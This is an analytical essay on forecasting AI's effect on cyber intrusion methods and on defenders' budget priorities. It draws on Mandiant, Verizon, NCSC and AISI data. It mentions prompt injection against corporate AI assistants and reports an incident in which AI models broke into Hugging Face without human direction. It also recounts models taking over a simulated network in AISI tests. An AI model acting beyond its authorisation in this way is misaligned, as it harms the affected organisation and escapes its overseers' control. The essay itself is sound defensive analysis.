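Email phishing fell from 22% of Mandiant's cases in 2022 to 6% in 2025, according to SecurityWeek's *M-Trends 2026* (Kovacs, 2026). Its log-odds fell from −1.27 to −2.75 over those three years, so *k*, the yearly fall in log-odds, is about 0.5. At that rate, a method takes about nine years to shrink from 90% of cases to 10%.

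The rate is much faster in the records of accounts that Anthropic banned. Guru and colleagues rated 33.5% of the account holders as medium risk or higher in the first half-year and 56.1% in the second. The log-odds rose by 0.93 in six months, so *k* is about 1.9 a year and the takeover time is about 2.4 years.

The phishing rate shows how fast email phishing declined as a way into networks, while the Anthropic rate shows how fast people who were already misusing AI moved on to riskier uses of it. The Anthropic rate doesn't measure how many attackers use AI or how they break in. A gang can hand most of its work to a model and still enter with stolen passwords.

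Both rates still help in imagining the future of a new vector that depends on AI, such as hijacking a company's AI assistant. Suppose such a vector accounts for 2% of intrusions at the end of 2026. Nobody has measured the actual share, but there is evidence that it is small. According to The Next Web's *UK cyber agency warns of AI-powered ransomware on infrastructure by 2028* (2026), the NCSC found that 88% of incidents at large organisations in the year to August 2026 began in one of four familiar ways: exploiting public-facing applications, phishing, misusing valid accounts or exploiting remote services. That leaves 12% for every other method, old or new.

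| Starting from 2% | Time to reach 10% | Time to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| Slow rate (*k* = 0.5) | 3.4 years | 7.8 years |
| Fast rate (*k* = 1.9) | 0.9 years | 2.0 years |

At the slow rate, the new vector would reach 10% of intrusions in the spring of 2030 and half in late 2034. At the fast rate, it would reach half by the end of 2028. If the starting share is really 1%, each date comes about 1.4 years later at the slow rate and a little over four months later at the fast rate. These dates depend far more on the rate than on the starting share.

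### How far to trust the rates

Two data points always give a straight line, even when the method doesn't fit. Other series that bear on the threat mix give quite different rates:

| Series | Change in share | Period | *k* per year | Takeover time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intrusions that one gang passes to another, Mandiant | 4% to 9% | 3 years | 0.3 | 15 years |
| Email phishing, Mandiant | 22% to 6% | 3 years | −0.5 | 9 years |
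| Exploited flaws, Verizon | 20% to 31% | 1 year | 0.6 | 7.5 years |
| Exploited flaws, Sophos survey | 32% to 18% | 1 year | −0.8 | 6 years |
| Riskier AI users, Guru and colleagues | 33.5% to 56.1% | Half a year | 1.9 | 2.4 years |
| Exploited flaws in ransomware cases, Beazley Security | 14% to 28% | 3 months | 3.5 | 1.3 years |

The figures for intrusions passed between gangs come from Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. A negative *k* means that the method's share is shrinking, and the takeover time is then how long the share would take to fall from 90% to 10%.

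Of the table's three figures for exploited flaws, one shows fast growth, one slow growth and one a decline. The sources count different victims, as their rankings of entry methods showed, and noise has a larger effect over short periods. Beazley Security's figure is a three-month change multiplied by four, which also multiplies any error by four. At that rate, exploited flaws would account for 48% of its ransomware cases in the last quarter of 2026 and 69% in the first quarter of 2027. Those shares look too high, but readers can check them against the next two reports.

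The phishing rate is also less reliable than it looks. Mandiant's shares from 2022 to 2025 were 22%, 17%, 14% and 6%, and more than 60% of the fall in log odds came in the last year, when Mandiant began counting live conversations separately from messages. Up to 2024 the rate was about 0.27, which gives a takeover time of about 16 years. With voice phishing added back in, the 2025 share is 17%, the rate since 2022 is about 0.1, and the takeover time is about 41 years.

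The fast rate could be too high or too low. If Guru and colleagues' 832 accounts were split evenly between the two half-years, chance alone could put *k* anywhere from about 1.3 to 2.4. If better detection explained half of the change, *k* would be about 0.9 and the takeover time would be nearly five years. The median account holder used Claude for 16 techniques in both halves, so the breadth of AI use hardly changed even as the risk scores rose.

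Fisher and Pry assumed that a new product with a few per cent of the market would go on to replace the old one entirely. Attackers' tools often don't follow this pattern. Cobalt Strike's Beacon rose from 24% of Mandiant's cases in 2020 to 28% in 2021. A forecaster who fitted Fisher and Pry's curve to those two points would have predicted 47% for 2025, but the actual figure was 2%. Defenders had learned to detect Beacon, whereas nothing comparable held back the products Fisher and Pry studied, such as margarine.

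Even a substitution that runs to completion can change speed along the way. Easingwood, Mahajan and Muller (1981), in *A nonsymmetric responding logistic model for forecasting technological substitution*, let the effect of imitation vary over time, so the second half of the S-curve need not mirror the first. Their model is more realistic, but it needs more data points than any of these series has.

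The model also tracks only shares, while displacement depends on the number of intrusions. If the total number grows at a continuous rate *G*, the number by old methods grows at *G* − *k*·*f*, so it starts to fall only when the new method's share exceeds *G*/*k*. If *G* is 0.2, which means about 22% more intrusions every year, and *k* is 0.5, the new method has to reach a 40% share before the number of intrusions by old methods falls. Starting from 2%, that takes about seven years. At the fast rate, the new method needs only a 10.5% share, which it reaches in eleven months.

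If intrusions grow much faster, old methods may never decline. Ransomware gangs named 66% more victims in the third quarter of 2026 than a year earlier, a continuous growth rate of about 0.51 a year. If all intrusions grew at that rate and *k* were 0.5, a new vector would need more than 100% of them before the number using old methods fell. That growth can't last forever, but while it does, a new vector can spread quickly without reducing the use of old methods.

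### How published forecasts have fared

The British government has published a series of forecasts that are old enough to check. Its intelligence assessors use fixed terms for probability. "Unlikely" means roughly 25% to 35%, "likely" 55% to 75%, "highly likely" 80% to 90%, and "almost certain" 95% or more.

The first of these, the NCSC's *The near-term impact of AI on the cyber threat*, came out in January 2024 and covered the next two years. The NCSC expected AI to add to the volume and impact of attacks, mostly by improving existing techniques, and to help novices most with phishing and other deception. It expected AI to help little with lateral movement and thought more advanced uses were unlikely before 2025. The forecast has held up well. GTG-1002, as Anthropic calls it, was the first well-documented campaign in which AI ran many stages of the attack, and it came to light in November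 2025.

But the 2024 assessment was wrong about what would hold attackers back. It expected a few capable states to benefit most because advanced uses would need good training data, and it considered whether some states had stockpiled enough malware to train a model. GTG-1002 instead used an ordinary commercial model with ordinary hacking tools. General-purpose models had improved so much that most attackers didn't need to train their own.

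The NCSC's *Impact of AI on cyber threat from now to 2027*, published in May 2025, was again right about the vectors, calling more attacks on unpatched systems "almost certain". Its boldest claim was that fully automated, end-to-end advanced attacks were "unlikely to 2027" and that skilled people would have to stay involved. GTG-1002 still relied on people at a few decision points. But in July 2026, OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face over a weekend without human direction, though nobody had intended the break-in.

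Something that a forecaster calls unlikely should still happen about three times in ten, so one such event doesn't prove the NCSC wrong. But its assessment of what models can do was out of date within 19 months. The warning that "technical surprise is likely" was probably the most useful sentence in the assessment.

Other careful summaries became outdated just as quickly. In the *International AI Safety Report* of February 2026, Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026) wrote that AI agents could reliably complete some programming tasks that take a person about half an hour. Two months later, Mythos Preview completed a simulated attack that would take an expert an estimated 20 hours, but in only three of ten attempts. The gap is smaller than it looks because the first figure measures reliable success and the second occasional success. Bengio and colleagues also thought it plausible that progress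 up to 2030 could slow, continue at its recent pace or accelerate dramatically.

Koch, an independent researcher, published a forecast in the spring of 2026 based on what he calls attack compression, a reduction in the time, skill, cost or coordination that an attacker needs for a step of an intrusion. His example is Copy Fail, a flaw in the core of the Linux operating system that lets anyone who can already run a program on a machine take full control of it. As AI makes it easier both to get into a machine and to take full control, a minor break-in becomes a serious one sooner.

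Koch expected better phishing and faster use of published flaws within six months. From six to 18 months, he expected partly automated reconnaissance and more attacks on companies' AI agents. From 18 to 36 months, he expected that criminals would rent out ready-made AI attack services and that capable attackers would use AI to find flaws and write exploits.

This last stage has already begun, judging by the criminal zero-day exploit that Google linked to AI. Koch's order of events still seems sensible, but his timeline was too slow. His nearest-term predictions are hard to assess because "more convincing phishing" could be true of almost any year.

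The NCSC's newest assessment, *Artificial intelligence and cyber intrusion*, extends its projections to 2028. According to AsiaOne's *UK cyber chief says the UK will face AI cyberattacks* (2026), the NCSC still thinks AI is more likely to scale up existing techniques than to find new vulnerabilities. RUSI's *Hostile States Behind 75% of Cyber Attacks on UK Infrastructure* describes a related forecast that by 2028 attackers will likely use AI to exploit known flaws in outdated technology at scale. Both forecasts describe growth in conventional methods.

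The most quoted of the new forecasts is that attackers are "highly likely" to use AI-powered malware in a ransomware attack on critical infrastructure by 2028. A single such attack would make the forecast true. If there were 100 ransomware attacks on critical infrastructure by then, and each had a 2% chance of involving AI-powered malware, the chance that at least one did would be 87%. The forecast could come true even if 98% of the attacks used no AI-powered malware.

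Some officials expect a much faster change. Martin (2026), in *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, quotes a June alert from the Five Eyes agencies, who said that AI would transform both attack and defence and that "the timeline is not years, it is months". Five months later, according to Martin, software makers were fixing far more flaws, but experts had not yet seen a corresponding rise in exploitation. Beazley Security did see exploitation rise sharply over the summer in its sample of ransomware cases, so the evidence is mixed.

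These forecasts have mostly been right about the direction of change, but AI capabilities arrived sooner than they predicted. Hardly any of them estimated the share or number of AI-enabled attacks, so it's impossible to judge how well they predicted the mix of attacks.

### The case for a sharp break

The mix of attacks can change abruptly if prices cross a threshold, rather than smoothly along an S-curve. In the work-averse model of mass attackers, a small drop in the cost of an exploit can make attackers use it immediately when they would otherwise have waited a long time. The evidence that AI has cut the cost of a whole intrusion, not only of the exploit, became much stronger in December 2026.

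AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) describes Zero Energy, the institute's hardest simulated network so far. The designers gave it stronger security than the earlier company network and deliberately left no route in for the models to find. KBY Technologies' *NCSC Says AI Has Taken a Step Change in Offensive Cyber Capability* (2026) reports that GPT-6.2 Astra took over the network in all 12 attempts and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that ran to the end, while GPT-5.6 Sol, which had nearly completed the earlier network, failed every time. AISI spent five months building Zero Energy, and models solved it the first time it was used.

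The median cost per success was $168 for GPT-6.2 Astra and $429 for GPT-6 Astra. AISI's lowest figure is about $50, for a run that took 5 hours and 18 minutes. If a typical victim paid a gang $50,000, attacks costing $168 each would pay for themselves if about one in 300 worked, so an attacker would have little reason to choose targets carefully.

Attackers can't simply buy this capability today, because AISI switched off the safeguards that the public versions have. But according to KBY Technologies, AISI's work suggests that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run privately, trail the best models by four to six months. The NCSC therefore expects comparable cyber capability to reach open models during 2027. After that, no company could block people from using it.

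A surge in newly found flaws would add to the effect. Martin quotes Richard Horne, head of the NCSC, saying that the Linux kernel project alone patched more than a thousand vulnerabilities in one month. Defenders are finding many of the new flaws, which helps anyone who installs the fixes. But organisations were already falling behind on patching in 2025, and faster releases of fixes would lengthen their backlog.

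Encryption and digital signatures protect logins, website connections and software updates, so breaking them could give attackers a way in that needs neither a software flaw nor a stolen password. In their *Joint statement from Anthropic and OpenAI on recent advances in cryptography*, published on 5 December 2026, the two companies said that they had restricted access to weaknesses they had found and saw no immediate threat to the public.

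In September, PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* reported that engineers using AI agents had twice broken the record for cracking RSA encryption keys. The record is now 896 bits, after six years at 829. Websites generally use keys of 2,048 bits or more, which are vastly harder to crack. Still, AI-assisted mathematics has made a serious break in widely used encryption less far-fetched, and such a break would change the mix of attacks in a way that past data could not predict.

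### The case for gradual change

Zero Energy had no defenders, cloud systems or real users, and it was smaller than most companies' networks. A misconfiguration also gave the models more internal access at the start than AISI had intended. KBY Technologies notes that AISI's results don't show whether a model could avoid detection, keep its access or cause harm in a live network. The NCSC thinks it "possible – perhaps likely" that the latest models could break into some British companies' networks, but it expects that defenders could detect such attacks.

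Cheap exploits also matter less for attacks on cloud services. Exploits were the way in for only 6% of the cloud intrusions that Mandiant investigated in 2025, according to Kovacs. Voice phishing led, followed by break-ins through another company at 17%, stolen credentials at 16%, email phishing at 15% and insiders at 14%. As organisations move their data to the cloud, many exploits can no longer reach it, but attackers can still get in by persuading an employee or buying a password.

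Email phishing accounts for 15% of cloud cases but only 6% of all cases, so attackers may be shifting it to different victims rather than giving it up. This makes a falling share weaker evidence that attackers are abandoning a method.

Past trends also suggest gradual change. The number of zero-days used in attacks fell back after 2023, and techniques have tended to last until someone changed the platform they relied on. Gangs that already have more victims than they can negotiate with also gain little from thousands more.

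But most of these points are about vectors, while the Zero Energy result is about labour, so both cases can be right. A criminal who now spends a week on each intrusion could soon run 50 at a time without changing how any of them begins. The two cases conflict mainly over exploited flaws, where a drop in the labour needed could quickly increase one conventional vector's share at the expense of the others. The case for a break seems stronger here than it did in the summer of 2026, but the rise in exploitation that officials expected has not appeared, which counts against it. Attackers may need another year to turn the capability into tools that ordinary criminals can use, just as they needed one to two years to spread ClickFix and data theft.

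### A forecast to the end of 2028

The ranges below are judgements, informed by the rates above. Each should contain the true figure about four times in five.

| | Late 2026 | End of 2028 | Most likely |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's share of attackers' work | 15–30%, a guess | 45–90% | 70% |
| Exploited flaws, as a share of Verizon's breaches | 31% in the latest report, on data to October 2025 | 25–55% | 40% |
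| New vectors that depend on AI systems | 2%, an assumption | 1–15% | 4% |

**AI's share of attackers' work** is measured in the hours people would otherwise have spent on intrusions, from choosing a target to sorting the stolen files. Counting actions would give a much higher figure, since an agent can try thousands of things that no person would have bothered with. With a starting share of 15% to 30% and rates between 0.9 and 1.9 a year, the model gives a share of 53% to 95% by the end of 2028. The forecast is a little lower because Anthropic's records leave out negotiation, money laundering and other work that is harder to hand over to AI.

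The early sign to watch is the use of AI for lateral movement. Only 6.5% of the account holders that Anthropic banned up to March 2026 had used Claude for it. If a similar study in 2027 finds more than 20%, attackers are handing the middle of the intrusion to AI as well as the preparation, and the upper half of the range becomes more likely. A figure still below 10% would make the lower half more likely, although careful attackers may by then have moved to private models.

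**Vectors** should change more slowly. If exploited flaws kept rising at the rate of Verizon's latest one-year increase, their share of breaches would go from 31% to 72% in the year to October 2028. This seems too high, because exploits have led Mandiant's ranking for six years without becoming dominant, and cloud intrusions rarely need them. But cheaper exploits and a growing backlog of fixes make some increase likely. There is perhaps a one in seven chance that exploited flaws will account for more than half of Verizon's breaches by then. The low end of the range allows for better patching and for more criminals using deception instead of exploits.

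Even if exploited flaws account for a larger share of intrusions, the number of password thefts and phishing attacks may not fall. There is about a one in five chance that stolen passwords and deception lead to fewer intrusions in 2028 than in 2025, in data compiled the same way. The most likely causes of such a drop would be better login systems and a wave of arrests.

The best early sign is Beazley Security's next quarterly figure for the share of ransomware cases that began with an exploited flaw. A result near the projected 48% would support the sharp break, while one near 28% would suggest that the summer's doubling was a one-off.

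**Wholly new attacks**, such as hijacking a company's AI assistant through a hidden instruction, have the widest projected range relative to their current share. They would grow from 2% to about 5% by the end of 2028 at the slow rate, and to 48% at the fast one. ClickFix is a better guide to the upper limit than the Anthropic data. It was one of the fastest-spreading intrusion methods of recent years, and it grew from almost nothing to at most 19% of one insurer's ransomware cases in a little over two years. Gangs using ClickFix could also readily make money by passing access on to ransomware crews, whereas it is uncertain how attackers would profit from hijacked assistants.

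The most likely share for these new attacks at the end of 2030 is about 10%, with a range of 2% to 35%. The range is wide because companies are still deciding how much their agents may do. An assistant that can approve payments is worth much more to a thief than one that can only summarise emails.

There is about a 5% chance that AI-enabled attacks will displace conventional intrusion methods before the end of 2028. Even if their share of all attacks rose from 2% to 15%, the number of conventional attacks would fall only if the total grew by less than about 17% a year. If the AI-enabled share reached 4%, the most likely figure, the total would have to be almost flat for conventional attacks to fall.

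The early sign that new attacks are starting to spread would be criminals renting out kits for hijacking AI assistants, with the developer taking a share of the proceeds. Ready-made tools like these helped ransomware and browser mining spread. A separate category for hijacked AI systems in Verizon's or Mandiant's annual report, with at least 3% of cases, would be firmer evidence but would probably arrive a year later.

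## How should defenders divide their effort?

A security team has to set next year's budget without knowing which of these forecasts will come true. It can still compare controls (measures that prevent intrusions or limit their damage). For each one, the team multiplies the share of intrusions it applies to by the fraction of those it would stop, then divides by the cost. The team repeats the calculation for other mixes of attacks that AI might plausibly produce. A control that scores well under every mix is worth buying now.

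### A worked example

In its latest figures, Verizon attributes 31% of breaches to exploited flaws and 6% to pretexting. If faster patching stopped 30% of the breaches that begin with an exploited flaw, it would prevent 9.3 of every 100 breaches. A check against live impersonation would prevent 3 of every 100 if it stopped half of the pretexting. For example, the help desk could call employees back on a number already on file before resetting their passwords.

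If exploited flaws kept their 31% share, pretexting would have to exceed about 19% of the total, three times its present share, before the call-back check prevented more intrusions than patching. If pretexting grew at the expense of all other methods equally, the threshold would be about 17%.

Costs can change how controls rank. The table adds two more controls, with invented costs and effects. Each cell shows the intrusions prevented per 100, with the same figure per $100,000 spent in brackets.

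| Control | Assumed effect | Yearly cost | Latest mix | Likely 2028 mix | 2028 mix with more attacks on AI systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Faster patching | Stops 30% of exploit-led intrusions | $200,000 | 9.3 (4.7) | 12 (6) | 9 (4.5) |
| Phishing-resistant login | Stops 50% of phishing and password abuse | $100,000 | 14.5 (14.5) | 12 (12) | 11 (11) |
| Call-back check | Stops 50% of pretexting | $40,000 | 3 (7.5) | 4 (10) | 4 (10) |
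| Limits on AI agents | Stop 50% of intrusions through AI systems | $30,000 | 1 (3.3) | 2 (6.7) | 7.5 (25) |

In the likely 2028 mix, exploited flaws make up 40%, phishing and passwords 24%, pretexting 8% and AI systems 4%. In the last column, exploited flaws make up 30%, phishing and passwords 22%, pretexting 8% and AI systems 15%. The stronger login does well in every column. Limits on AI agents rank last today and first in the last column. They are cheap, so a company loses little by adopting them early.

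This calculation needs some corrections. Attackers blocked by one control may switch to another method, as card fraudsters did after chip cards arrived. If half of the attackers stopped by patching got in with stolen passwords instead, patching would prevent 4.65 intrusions per 100 rather than 9.3. Controls can also help after an attacker gets in. According to the Center for Internet Security's *Cybersecurity Hygiene Reinforced by the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (2026), credential abuse was the way in for 13% of the breaches Verizon studied but played some part in 39%. The table therefore probably undervalues stronger logins.

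Counting intrusions also gives a small fraud the same weight as a ruinous shutdown. At-Bay's *2026 InsurSec Report* (2026) draws on more than 100,000 policy years of claims at At-Bay, an American cyber insurer that also sells security services. Of its 2025 claims, 52% began with email and 24% with remote-access services, such as the VPN gateways that let staff connect from home. But the average email claim cost $109,000, while the average remote-access claim cost $433,000. Multiplying each share by its average cost puts remote access at about 53% of losses and email at about 29%.

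There is also a limit to how much a company should spend on security. In 2002 Lawrence Gordon and Martin Loeb, of the University of Maryland, modelled spending in which each extra dollar reduces the chance of a breach by less than the one before. For the types of spending-risk curve they studied, a company should never spend more than about 37% of the loss it would expect without that spending. The $370,000 of controls in the table would therefore make sense only for a company that expected to lose at least $1 million a year without them. *A stochastic Gordon-Loeb model for optimal cybersecurity investment under clustered attacks* (2025) extends the approach to attacks that arrive in bursts, as they can when several gangs start exploiting the same new flaw.

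### What changes when AI runs the attack

Several of the most useful controls work the same way against a person, a script or an AI model. Patching a flaw closes it to all three. A phishing-resistant login, such as a passkey or a physical security key, works only with the genuine website, so an employee can't give it away to a fake page, however convincing the email was. Separating parts of a network slows any intruder down. In Balassone and colleagues' tests, the layout of the network mattered more than the AI defending it.

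Backups also work against any attacker who encrypts files, provided the company keeps a copy that an intruder can't reach and has practised restoring it. They don't help when criminals threaten to publish stolen data. Insurance Journal's *Chubb* (2026) reports that the insurer Resilience, seeing more attacks that rely on data theft alone, has urged companies to shift their emphasis from recovery to prevention.

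The value of detection and response depends on speed. If an intruder needs four hours to get from the first login to encrypting files, a security team that notices and cuts off access within one hour prevents the encryption. If AI shortens the attack to 30 minutes, the same team will nearly always be too late. A small improvement in response time can therefore make no difference or a large one, depending on whether it lets the team act before the attacker finishes.

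Attackers also often strike outside office hours. Two-thirds of the attacks by Akira, the ransomware gang behind over 40% of At-Bay's ransomware claims in 2025, came at night or at weekends, and many went from entry to encryption within hours or even minutes. In one case, Akira's attackers used stolen VPN credentials to probe 126 machines at 2:10 in the morning. A team working only office hours would not have noticed until morning, but At-Bay's monitoring team noticed within ten minutes and shut the attackers out within 15.

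Limits on what AI agents may do are the one group of controls that companies wouldn't need without AI. Koch recommends that companies list every agent they run, give each one only the access it needs, require a person's approval for risky actions and keep a way to reverse mistakes. These steps limit the harm if an assistant follows hidden instructions, though they don't stop those instructions from reaching it. They also help when an agent does damage without any attacker. The main drawback is inconvenience, since an assistant that must ask before sending a payment saves its owner less time.

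### Which controls reduce losses?

There are few good measurements to replace the table's invented percentages. The insurance broker Marsh McLennan compared companies' answers to a security questionnaire with their claims in *Incident response planning emerges as a key cybersecurity control* (2025). Companies that regularly rehearsed their response to a breach were 13% less likely to suffer a serious incident. Each extra 25 percentage points of computers running endpoint detection (software that watches for suspicious behaviour) was associated with a 10% lower likelihood of a breach. Companies with phishing-resistant logins were 9% less likely to be breached than those with weaker multi-factor authentication.

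These are correlations, and a well-run company that rehearses for a breach is also likely to patch promptly. The questionnaire's rankings have also changed. In Marsh's 2023 study, according to Computer Weekly, training was among the less effective controls, while patching serious flaws was associated with a likelihood of a cyber incident 2.19 times lower. InsuranceNewsNet's *Groundbreaking research from Marsh McLennan reveals direct link between key cybersecurity controls* defines that control as patching within seven days. By 2025, awareness training and phishing tests ranked fourth of the 12 controls.

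Experimental evidence supports the lower ranking. Ho, Mirian and colleagues, in *Understanding the Efficacy of Phishing Training in Practice*, tested training on more than 19,500 staff at UC San Diego Health, a hospital system. The staff received simulated phishing emails for eight months in 2023. Those who clicked saw one of four kinds of training page, or only an error message if they had been randomly assigned to the control group. Training lowered the average failure rate by only 2%. More than half of the training sessions ended within ten seconds, which may explain much of why the effect was so small.

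Even if that 2% means a drop of two percentage points from a typical failure rate of 10%, the company benefits little, because an attacker needs only one click. If the attacker emails 20 employees who decide independently, the chance that at least one clicks falls from 88% to 81%.

Training may even make staff more likely to click on phishing emails. Hydari, Adjerid and colleagues (2026), in *Breaking Bad Email Habits*, followed 19,341 university employees through 17 simulated campaigns. People who clicked on one fake email had a 20% chance of clicking on the next, compared with 9% for everyone else. They attribute most of this gap to lasting differences between people, but estimate that clicking and then seeing the training page raised the chance of another click by 1.4 to 7.1 percentage points. Training pages that encouraged staff to report suspicious messages, or that appealed to emotion,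 largely removed the effect.

*Sustaining Cyber Awareness* (2025) reports a much better result, a 52% reduction in susceptibility within six to eight months of continuous training. But in Ho and colleagues' trial, some fake emails fooled 1% or 2% of staff and others more than 30%, so susceptibility could fall that much without any learning if later emails happened to be easier to spot. Ho and colleagues' randomised comparison with untrained staff deserves more weight. A company might still run exercises to teach staff to report attacks, since one early report can protect everyone else.

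The best evidence for round-the-clock monitoring comes from a company that sells it. At-Bay's *6 key findings from the 2025 InsurSec Rankings Report* found that 91% of Akira cases involving SonicWall devices in the third quarter of 2025 ended in full encryption, and that every company that escaped had professionally managed endpoint detection. The software alone did not reliably prevent attacks, as 60% of Akira's victims in 2025 had a leading product. But these figures don't establish how many monitored companies Akira encrypted anyway. They could also understate the benefit of monitoring, because a company whose monitors stopped the attack early may never have filed a claim.

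Insurers' results offer indirect support. According to *Underwriting the Agent Economy* (2026), the best-performing quarter of large cyber insurers consistently pay out a much smaller share of their premiums than the market as a whole. The paper credits this partly to the controls these insurers require, though choosing safer customers must also help. But researchers have generally doubted that insurers make anyone safer, partly because insured victims can more easily pay ransoms, which encourages criminals.

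How much an organisation gains from new controls also depends on the defences it already has. *Measuring likelihood in cybersecurity* (2025) compared incidents before and after 15 organisations adopted recommended sets of controls. The four financial firms improved by only 4% to 9%, probably because they already had strict defences. The study had no comparison group, so some of the improvement at the other organisations may have happened anyway. Still, a company that copies another's priorities may spend money on protection it already has.

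### Are the basics enough?

The Center for Internet Security sums up the lesson of Verizon's 2026 data as "Refinement, Not Revolution". Companies can reduce the risk from exploited flaws by keeping a list of their software and patching it steadily, and the risk from stolen passwords by improving logins and limiting permissions. In 83% of the cases where intruders gained extra permissions, they did not exploit a flaw, so careful configuration would have helped more than patching in those cases. The Center publishes the controls it recommends, and Verizon recommends them too. The Center's argument depends on how attackers currently get in, which AI has changed little.

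In *Uplifted Attackers, Human Defenders*, Benjamin Murphy and Twm Stone dispute the pace but not the list. They are concerned about "trailing-edge organizations", which run old software, have few security staff, patch late and have mostly escaped notice so far. They think AI will make attacks cheaper, let less skilled people attempt them and make culprits harder to identify. They cite a British government survey in which only 32% of businesses had a policy of installing security updates within two weeks, and 40% used two-factor authentication.

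Their main example is Equifax, an American credit-reporting company. In March 2017 the makers of Apache Struts, a component for building web applications, disclosed a serious flaw. Equifax's staff started patching at once and thought they had finished within days, but they missed an application in an old part of the network. Intruders found it in May and stayed for 76 days, taking records on about 148 million Americans. Auditors had told Equifax years earlier that it needed a reliable inventory of its systems and automatic patching. Spending after a breach couldn't have provided these quickly, and if many companies are attacked at once, they will also compete for the same few specialists.

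When attackers speed up, faster patching can prevent more intrusions than before and still leave a company at greater risk. Suppose attackers will eventually try a new flaw against a company, taking 60 days on average, with the same chance of trying it on any given day. If the company patches after 30 days, it has a 39% chance of being hit first. Patching after seven days cuts that to 11%. If AI brings the attackers' average down to ten days, the risk rises to 95% with the 30-day schedule and 50% with the seven-day one. The faster schedule now prevents 45 intrusions per 100 such flaws instead of 28, but its 50% risk is higher than the 39% that the slower schedule used to carry.

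In this example, the fraction of intrusions stopped by faster patching falls from 72% to 47%, so a team should recalculate that fraction each year along with the mix. This drop also supports Murphy and Stone's claim that catching up with today's best companies won't be enough.

At-Bay's insurance claims suggest that being small already offers less protection than it did. Ransomware claims from companies with under $25 million in revenue became 21% more frequent in 2025, and their average cost rose 40% to $422,000. Akira looked for vulnerable SonicWall devices and attacked whoever owned one, which didn't require AI. But these small companies still filed claims at less than a quarter of the rate of companies with revenues above $100 million, so obscurity, or having fewer systems, still offers some protection.

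On the evidence so far, the Center for Internet Security is right about what to do, and Murphy and Stone are right that many organisations do it too slowly. Their prediction of a surge in attacks on neglected companies is less certain, because gangs may not be able to handle many more victims. A company would gain from patching its internet-facing systems faster whether or not that surge comes.

### The price of pessimism

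Planning for the most capable attacker has drawbacks. Galinkin, Pountourakis and Mancoridis (2024), in *The Price of Pessimism for Automated Defense*, measured them in a simulated network of 50 computers. They trained two agents against each other, one spreading ransomware and the other defending. In the pessimistic version, the attacker could see everything the defender saw, including its alerts. In the optimistic version, the attacker could see only the machines it controlled and their neighbours, which is closer to a real intruder's position. Some alerts were false alarms, as in real life.

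Galinkin and colleagues then ran each trained defender against both kinds of attacker, 500 times each. The optimistic defender, which had trained against the less informed attacker, did better on average. The pessimistic defender had learned to overreact. It spent 42% of its actions on restoring machines to their original state, the most expensive option, compared with 33% for the optimistic one. It also put less effort into making machines harder to attack.

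Part of the gap in this experiment may come from the training method, since the pessimistic defender learned to limit its losses rather than find ways to win. Each defender also did relatively better against the type of attacker it had trained with. The experiment is about attackers who know too much, whereas AI's best-documented gains are in speed and cost, so a company that assumes faster attackers may be right.

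Defenders can make the same mistake when they set a budget. At the forecast's fastest rate, attacks through AI systems would reach 48% of intrusions by the end of 2028. A team that believed this would expect limits on AI agents to prevent 24 of every 100 intrusions, far more than patching. If it cut its faster patching to pay for the limits and the true share turned out to be 4%, it would prevent 2 intrusions per 100 instead of 12. The opposite mistake would do less harm in this example. If the team kept the faster patching, skipped the limits and the share reached 15%, it would fail to prevent 7.5 intrusions per 100.

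### Three organisations

A small organisation should start from how little it can expect to lose in a typical year. Risk & Insurance's *Cyber Claims Frequency Rises but Severity Falls as Businesses Improve Defensive Posture* (2026) reports that 1.54% of the insurer Coalition's policyholders made a claim in 2025, for an average of $116,000. The average loss was therefore about $1,800 per policyholder, too little to justify hiring a security team. A rare serious incident could still close the business, so insurance and a few cheap security habits make more sense than buying many security products.

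The inexpensive measures are automatic updates, phishing-resistant logins for email and remote access, and a backup that someone has tried to restore. A firm with an old VPN device should replace it with a service whose provider does the patching. *Assessing Effectiveness of Cyber Essentials Technical Controls* (2024) reconstructed 45 incidents and supports adding backups to Cyber Essentials, the British government's basic cybersecurity scheme. In its assessment, education would have helped in 23 of those incidents, but that assumes people act on what they are taught, which the hospital trial gives reason to doubt.

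Payment fraud is the most common claim at At-Bay. Calling a known number before changing a supplier's bank details can help prevent it and costs almost nothing. If the money has already gone, reporting the fraud quickly helps. Victims who told At-Bay within three days recovered at least some of the money 70% of the time, compared with 27% for those who waited more than a month.

A large firm usually already owns the right tools, so it should spend more of its effort closing gaps in their coverage. It needs an inventory that doesn't depend on anyone's memory, and a measure of how long patches take to reach the last affected machine rather than the typical one. Murphy and Stone would also give one executive the power to overrule other departments when a fix is urgent. Koch suggests ranking flaws by how easily attackers can combine them, because a minor flaw on a server that builds the company's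 software may be worse than a severe one on an isolated machine.

Large firms are also likely to have the most AI agents. In the likely 2028 mix, limits on those agents account for 8% of the table's total cost and about 7% of the protection, which suggests giving them slightly under a tenth of new spending. The firm should raise that share sharply if its agents can move money or change customers' records.

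For a hospital, power company or water utility, rare, severe attacks matter more than typical ones. A 1% yearly chance of a $100 million shutdown is an expected loss of $1 million a year, four times the expected loss from a 50% yearly chance of a $500,000 fraud. The operator should begin with the systems whose failure would endanger people, and work out how an intruder could reach them. It should keep office computers on a separate network from industrial or medical equipment, isolate machines that it can't patch, and practise operating by hand.

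Defenders should also assume that an attacker may already be inside the network. Rahi, Siddika and colleagues (2026), in *A Decade of Healthcare Cyber Threats*, found that five long campaigns by groups, or using methods, linked to attacks on healthcare lasted 517 days on average. The sample is tiny and includes only campaigns that investigators made public, but the two longest ran for two years, which is a good reason to keep logs for years rather than months. Rahi and colleagues also argue that attackers can reach hospitals' AI systems with the techniques they already use, so the first protection for a diagnostic model is the ordinary security of the network around it.

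Hospitals have more reason than ordinary companies to assume the worst, because a missed attack does much more harm. But a hospital that disconnects its patient records over a false alarm also puts patients at risk. Its managers should decide in advance which systems staff may cut off on suspicion alone and which need a second opinion.

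## Where should governments put their attention?

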